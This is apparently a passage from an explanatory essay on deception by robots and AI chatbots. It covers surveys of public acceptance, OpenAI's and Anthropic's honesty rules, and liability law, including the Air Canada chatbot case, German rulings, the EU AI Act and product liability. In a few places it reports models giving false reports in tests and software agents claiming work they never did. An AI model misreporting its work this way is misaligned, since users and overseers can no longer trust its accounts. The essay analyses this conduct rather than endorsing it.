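Recruiting more participants would not solve this problem. With roughly 165 readers, the average for Maria's story has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is a fairly precise estimate of what such people think of that story. But the study tested only one lie about the world. If average approval varied from one such lie to another with a standard deviation of 40 points, the average for all lies about the world could plausibly be anywhere from about −56 to the top of the scale.

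Rosero and colleagues recommend using several stories for each type of deception, and templates that researchers can adapt to all three types. In a simple version, a robot would lie about the world, feign a state or conceal one, each once for the patient's benefit and once for the company's. Comparing these six stories would begin to separate the effect of the type of deception from the effect of the motive.

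### Risk and age

Cruz and colleagues, a team mostly from Georgia Tech and Penn State, asked about a wider range of situations in three online surveys in early 2023. In the first, 86 people judged deception by a human. In the second, 82 people judged the same deception by a robot, and in the third, 78 people did so after watching videos of most of the situations. The table shows the share of answers that accepted deception:

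| Situation | Human | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an older adult false encouragement about sorting pills | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Falsely promising to catch a child who jumps into a pool | 29% | 18% | 33% (text only) |
| Letting an older adult win or cheat at Connect 4 | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Letting a child win or cheat at Connect 4 | 71% | 51% | 51% |

People were much less willing to accept deception when it could lead to physical harm. In every survey, the most common reason people gave for rejecting any deception about the pills was that a mistake could be dangerous or even fatal. This may be why people who would be appalled if a robot lied about a dose seem to tolerate the same robot lying about a dead husband. But the risky situations also differed from the games in other ways. For example, the promise at the pool was a lie about the instructor's intentions,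 which Danaher does not count as deception about the world.

The evidence on age is weaker. When the learner was calm and doing well, people in all three surveys accepted deceiving the child more often than deceiving the older adult. In the robot survey without videos, 32 people accepted it for the child and 13 for the older adult. But the child was learning to swim and the adult was sorting pills, so the task could explain the difference. When the task was Connect 4 for both, age made no consistent difference.

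Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge deception by robots and humans similarly, which would fit the parity argument as a description of what people think. In the child's game, however, 71 per cent of answers accepted deception by a human and only 51 per cent accepted it by a robot. Small differences mean little, because acceptance was 18 per cent in one robot survey and 33 per cent in the other, even though both described the pool only in writing.

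Some of the reported statistics also call for caution. The significance tests counted every answer separately, although the 613 answers about the pills came from 86 people, and this makes the results look more certain than they are. The article's discussion reports that 62 per cent rejected the robot's deception in the games after seeing the videos, but the article's counts give 49 per cent.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

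A company that builds a care robot on a general-purpose language model also has to deal with the model developer's rules on honesty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, says that by default they should not mislead users, either by making statements they know are untrue or by deliberately leaving out information that would materially change the user's understanding. White lies break this rule too, even when they are kind.

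As of October 2025, the rules make an exception for consent. Users can ask the model to lie to them, but the businesses that build products on it can't tell it to lie to users.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is stricter about white lies. It says Claude should not tell even those that many people consider harmless, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift. It also rules out misleading people with technically true statements. Honesty is not one of the constitution's absolute limits, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one. Claude may still keep an opinion to itself or choose what to emphasise out of compassion. It may also say false things when both sides understand that it isn't speaking for itself, as when it plays a character.

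Anthropic's reasons for holding Claude to a strict standard of honesty bear on the parity argument. It says that honesty is central to human ethics and that Claude's position and influence in society are unlike a person's, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Thezvi avoids white lies but acknowledges that many good people tell them more freely, so Anthropic's standard for Claude is stricter than the one many good people follow. Danaher could reply that the stricter standard is still consistent with parity, because a human who talked with millions of people every day would have the same reason to be strict.

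Under either set of rules, a robot should not tell the woman that her husband is alive unless an exception applies. The rules differ more on changing the subject. Saying "Tell me how you met" seems acceptable under Anthropic's rules as long as it doesn't suggest that he is alive. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, it might count as misleading her by omission, because the fact it leaves out, his death, would change her understanding.

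OpenAI's exception for consent suggests another possibility. Early in her illness, the woman could tell the robot, "If I ever ask where Tom is, don't tell me he's dead." The lie would then be her choice rather than the care company's or her daughter's. But she may later forget that she agreed to it and be unable to change her mind, so someone would have to keep checking that the lie still comforted her.

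Neither document guarantees what a robot will say. Models break their developers' rules, as both companies' models did when they gave false reports in recent tests. A care company could also bypass the language model by programming the robot to play a recorded sentence whenever the woman asks for her husband.

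## Who is responsible, and what do law and standards require?

Suppose a shop robot tells a customer that a table is solid oak when it is oak veneer over chipboard, and she pays €600 for it. Danaher thinks it is always important to ask whose motives such a statement really serves, which is the Cyrano de Bergerac question. In the play, a woman doesn't know who really wrote her letters. Similarly, the customer may take the robot for a neutral source of information when a sales manager wrote what it says.

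### Maker, deployer, owner and user

Several parties could be responsible for the robot's statement. The maker designs and trains the robot. The deployer, here the shop, puts it to work and decides its job. The owner might be a leasing company that has never seen the shop. The user is whoever talks to the robot, here the customer. The table's manufacturer may also matter, because it supplies the product description.

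| Why the robot says "solid oak" | Whose purpose this serves |
|---|---|
| The shop's manager told it to describe every table this way | The shop's |
| The maker trained it to maximise sales, and it learned that "solid oak" sells | The maker's, and the shop's if the manager knew |
| The table's manufacturer supplied a false description | The manufacturer's |
| Another customer taught it to say so as a prank | The prankster's |
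| It misread "oak veneer" on the label | Nobody's |

The shop gains from the sale in every row, so its profit doesn't show that the false statement served its purposes. To find out, someone would have to check the manager's instructions, the maker's training targets and the manufacturer's data. The leasing company has no purpose in any of these cases unless its rent depends on sales.

The customer can often get her money back without answering the Cyrano question, because in many countries she has a claim against the shop if the table doesn't match its description. The question matters more when the shop tries to recover its loss from the robot's maker or the table's manufacturer, and when a regulator decides whom to punish.

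### The Air Canada chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. It also linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't give a refund.

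Moffatt took the dispute to a tribunal in British Columbia that decides small claims. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a case of *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to show that:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care;
2. its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
3. it made the statement negligently;
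4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement;
5. this reliance caused a loss.

Nothing on this list requires an intention to deceive, so Rivers could decide the case without knowing why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada told him nothing about how the chatbot worked.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

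Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Finally, the airline relied on the terms of its contract, but it never gave Rivers a copy.

Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Two errors in his arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt 20 dollars.

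The case became famous but is a weak precedent. The legal academic Steve Hedley, in an email headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". For example, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care but did not say what that would have involved. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence.

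Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but someone whose home robot says aloud that the stove is off will rarely have such good evidence.

### Two German rulings in 2026

Aesthetify is a German cosmetic clinic run by two doctors. In April 2025, its chatbot said that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither held that qualification, and two other specialist titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic on 12 May 2026.

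The clinic defended itself more thoroughly than Air Canada had. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided to make the false statements. It added that another company had built the chatbot using only accurate texts from the clinic, and that customers know AI makes mistakes.

The judges held that the chatbot was only a technical tool the clinic used to communicate with customers. After the complaint, the clinic had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The judges took these changes, which ended the false claims, as good evidence that the clinic controlled the chatbot. They also thought the clinic should have foreseen that customers would ask about specialists, because people considering cosmetic surgery care about a doctor's qualifications.

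They rejected the argument about customers too. In their view, many people especially trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. They added that the clinic would hardly have installed the chatbot if customers distrusted it.

The reasoning about control is strongest when the question is obvious and the fix is easy. It is weaker for a robot that misreports the state of a stove, because filters can block a single word but can't prevent every such error. The judges did not decide whether a company would be liable if a user's leading question had provoked the false answer.

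The court ordered the clinic to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awarded no damages to patients. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026. Eckert (2026) writes in *Liability for AI* that Swiss courts would probably reach a similar conclusion.

The Regional Court of Munich took a similar view of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, after they falsely connected two publishers to scams. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, none of the sources that Google linked to made the connection, so the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and issued a temporary injunction. Google said it would appeal.

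Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court also rejected the defence that users can check the summaries for themselves. The Prindle Institute (2026) similarly argues that a person who says something false still owes an apology, even if he reminded his listener that he might be wrong. If he were worried about being wrong, he could have withdrawn the statement or not made it.

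However, the Munich case protects the companies that Google's summaries described, not the people who read them. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the case rests on a company's right not to have others make false factual claims about it. A reader who needlessly cancelled a subscription because of the summary would need a different legal basis for a claim.

The law firm DLA Piper, in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care. This reading fits the Hamm ruling better than Moffatt's case, where Rivers still required negligence.

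Strict liability would be expensive for companies whose products sometimes produce false statements. Techdirt warns that some might withdraw their services from countries that adopt the Munich court's position. It quotes Schneier, who accepts that many uses of AI agents might become unprofitable and argues that the law doesn't have to accommodate untrustworthy systems. The effect on companies depends largely on the remedy. A company can treat occasional damages as a business cost, as an airline does when an employee gives a customer the wrong fare, but it can't do this with an injunction that forbids it to repeat a statement.

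### The European Union's rules on deception

The EU's AI Act prohibits some deceptive uses of AI outright. Article 5(1)(a), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
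3. As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

If the shop's manager told the robot to lie about the table, the first three conditions might hold, but losing a few hundred euros is probably not significant harm. A diagnostics robot that frightened a healthy patient into surgery would be a much stronger case.

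The second condition covers unintended effects, but the word "purposefully" in the first seems to exclude honest mistakes, such as misreading a label. The robot trained to maximise sales is harder to classify, because people disagree about whether a trained tendency counts as a purpose.

This ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) gives the same figures in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* for the ban on AI-generated intimate images, which was added to the article on 2 December 2026.

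That addition came from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendments withdrew nothing already in force but delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months. One of those duties, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, is probably the closest thing in the Act to a rule against unintended false statements. It will cover only high-risk systems, such as AI safety components in surgical robots.

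An older law is more useful to the customer with the table. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans businesses from misleading consumers in ways likely to affect a decision about a purchase. The court in Hamm applied Germany's version of it. A business can breach the directive without intending to deceive or causing significant harm, and true statements count if they mislead. If the robot said "The top is real oak" to stop the customer from asking about the chipboard underneath, the shop could still be in breach.

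The directive can also apply to a single honest mistake. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice held that a Hungarian cable company had engaged in a misleading practice by telling one customer the wrong end date for his billing period, even though the company hadn't meant to mislead him and he could have found out the right date himself. If the same rule applies to machines, the shop is responsible even when its robot has only misread a label.

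### Deceptive practices in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. As in Europe, the Commission doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. Falsely describing a table as "solid oak" would easily meet this test, since buyers usually can't see inside a table and will pay more for solid wood.

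Customers themselves can't sue under the federal act, so the woman with the table would have to rely on state consumer law or her contract with the shop. As of June 2026, DLA Piper had found no American ruling like the Canadian or German ones.

Under a 2025 California law, AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. A shop in California could therefore still blame the manufacturer that supplied the false description.

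### Rules about a machine's nature

In 2010, experts brought together by the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council drew up five principles for robotics. Under the fourth, robots are manufactured artefacts that "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and their machine nature should be transparent.

The main concern behind the principle, as its second half shows, was that people would mistake a robot for something alive. A robot with visible wheels and a badge identifying it as a machine would satisfy that half and could still sell veneer as oak. The first half could cover a robot designed to lie to confused customers, but not one that misreads a label. The principles are not law. The fifth, which says that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, would be more useful to the customer.

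Article 50(1) of the AI Act is binding but has a similar limit. It requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. According to the law firm COBALT's *digital omnibus on ai*, Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026 despite the year's other delays. Air Canada's chatbot would probably have complied, because Moffatt doesn't seem to have mistaken it for an employee.

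*IEEE 7001*, a voluntary engineering standard from 2021, comes closer to covering false statements about the world. It defines transparency as passing on honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. To meet one of the levels for users, a robot must be able to explain what it has just done.

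If an owner asked a robot of this kind why it had said the stove was off, it might answer that it had received no reading and had assumed the stove was off, as it usually is. The owner would then know that the robot had guessed. But the standard doesn't limit how often the robot's reports can be wrong, so the robot could keep making mistakes even if it explained them honestly.

### Between deception and defect

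When nobody intended a machine to give a false account, the natural alternative is to treat the machine as a faulty product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes this easier. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under rules from 1985.

Under the new directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, which could include a robot's logs. They can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

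The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or the loss of data used for work. It counts software, but not information, as a product, which could cause difficulty when the fault lies in the information a machine gives.

An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that, under the old rules, the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A stove robot that misreports a burner's state because its sensor has failed seems more like a faulty smoke alarm than a newspaper, but a chatbot that repeats bad medical advice is harder to classify.

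The table shows how the European rules might apply to four unintended false accounts:

| False account | Result | Deception rules | New product liability rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot says the stove is off when it is on | A fire damages the kitchen | Probably not | Probably |
| A robot says the stove is off when it is on | The owner notices in time | Probably not | No, because there is no damage |
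| A shop robot misreads a label | The customer overpays for a table | Yes, as a misleading commercial practice | No, because the loss is financial |
| A software agent says it has filed a tax return, but it hasn't | The user pays a penalty | Probably not | No, because the loss is financial |

The deception rules probably don't cover the stove or the tax return, because the AI Act's ban applies only to purposeful techniques and the law on commercial practices concerns decisions about buying, paying for or keeping a product. Going to bed and failing to file a tax return are not such decisions.

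The user with the tax penalty would have to rely on her contract or on a claim like Moffatt's. She might struggle to show that the company was careless, since it could produce months of safety tests. It could also point to a warning telling her to check the agent's work. Rivers and the German judges were unsympathetic to similar arguments, but their cases involved companies dealing with the public through their own websites. A court might expect more caution from someone who had chosen an AI agent to do her taxes. In many of the false accounts that researchers have found in software agents, the agent likewise reports work it never did.

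The company's position changes once it knows about the problem. Suppose it learns from its own tests that the agent falsely reports one tax return in 50 as filed, and it keeps advertising the agent as reliable. The agent's false report may still be unintended, but the advertisement is now a misleading statement by the company, and the user relied on it when she bought the product.
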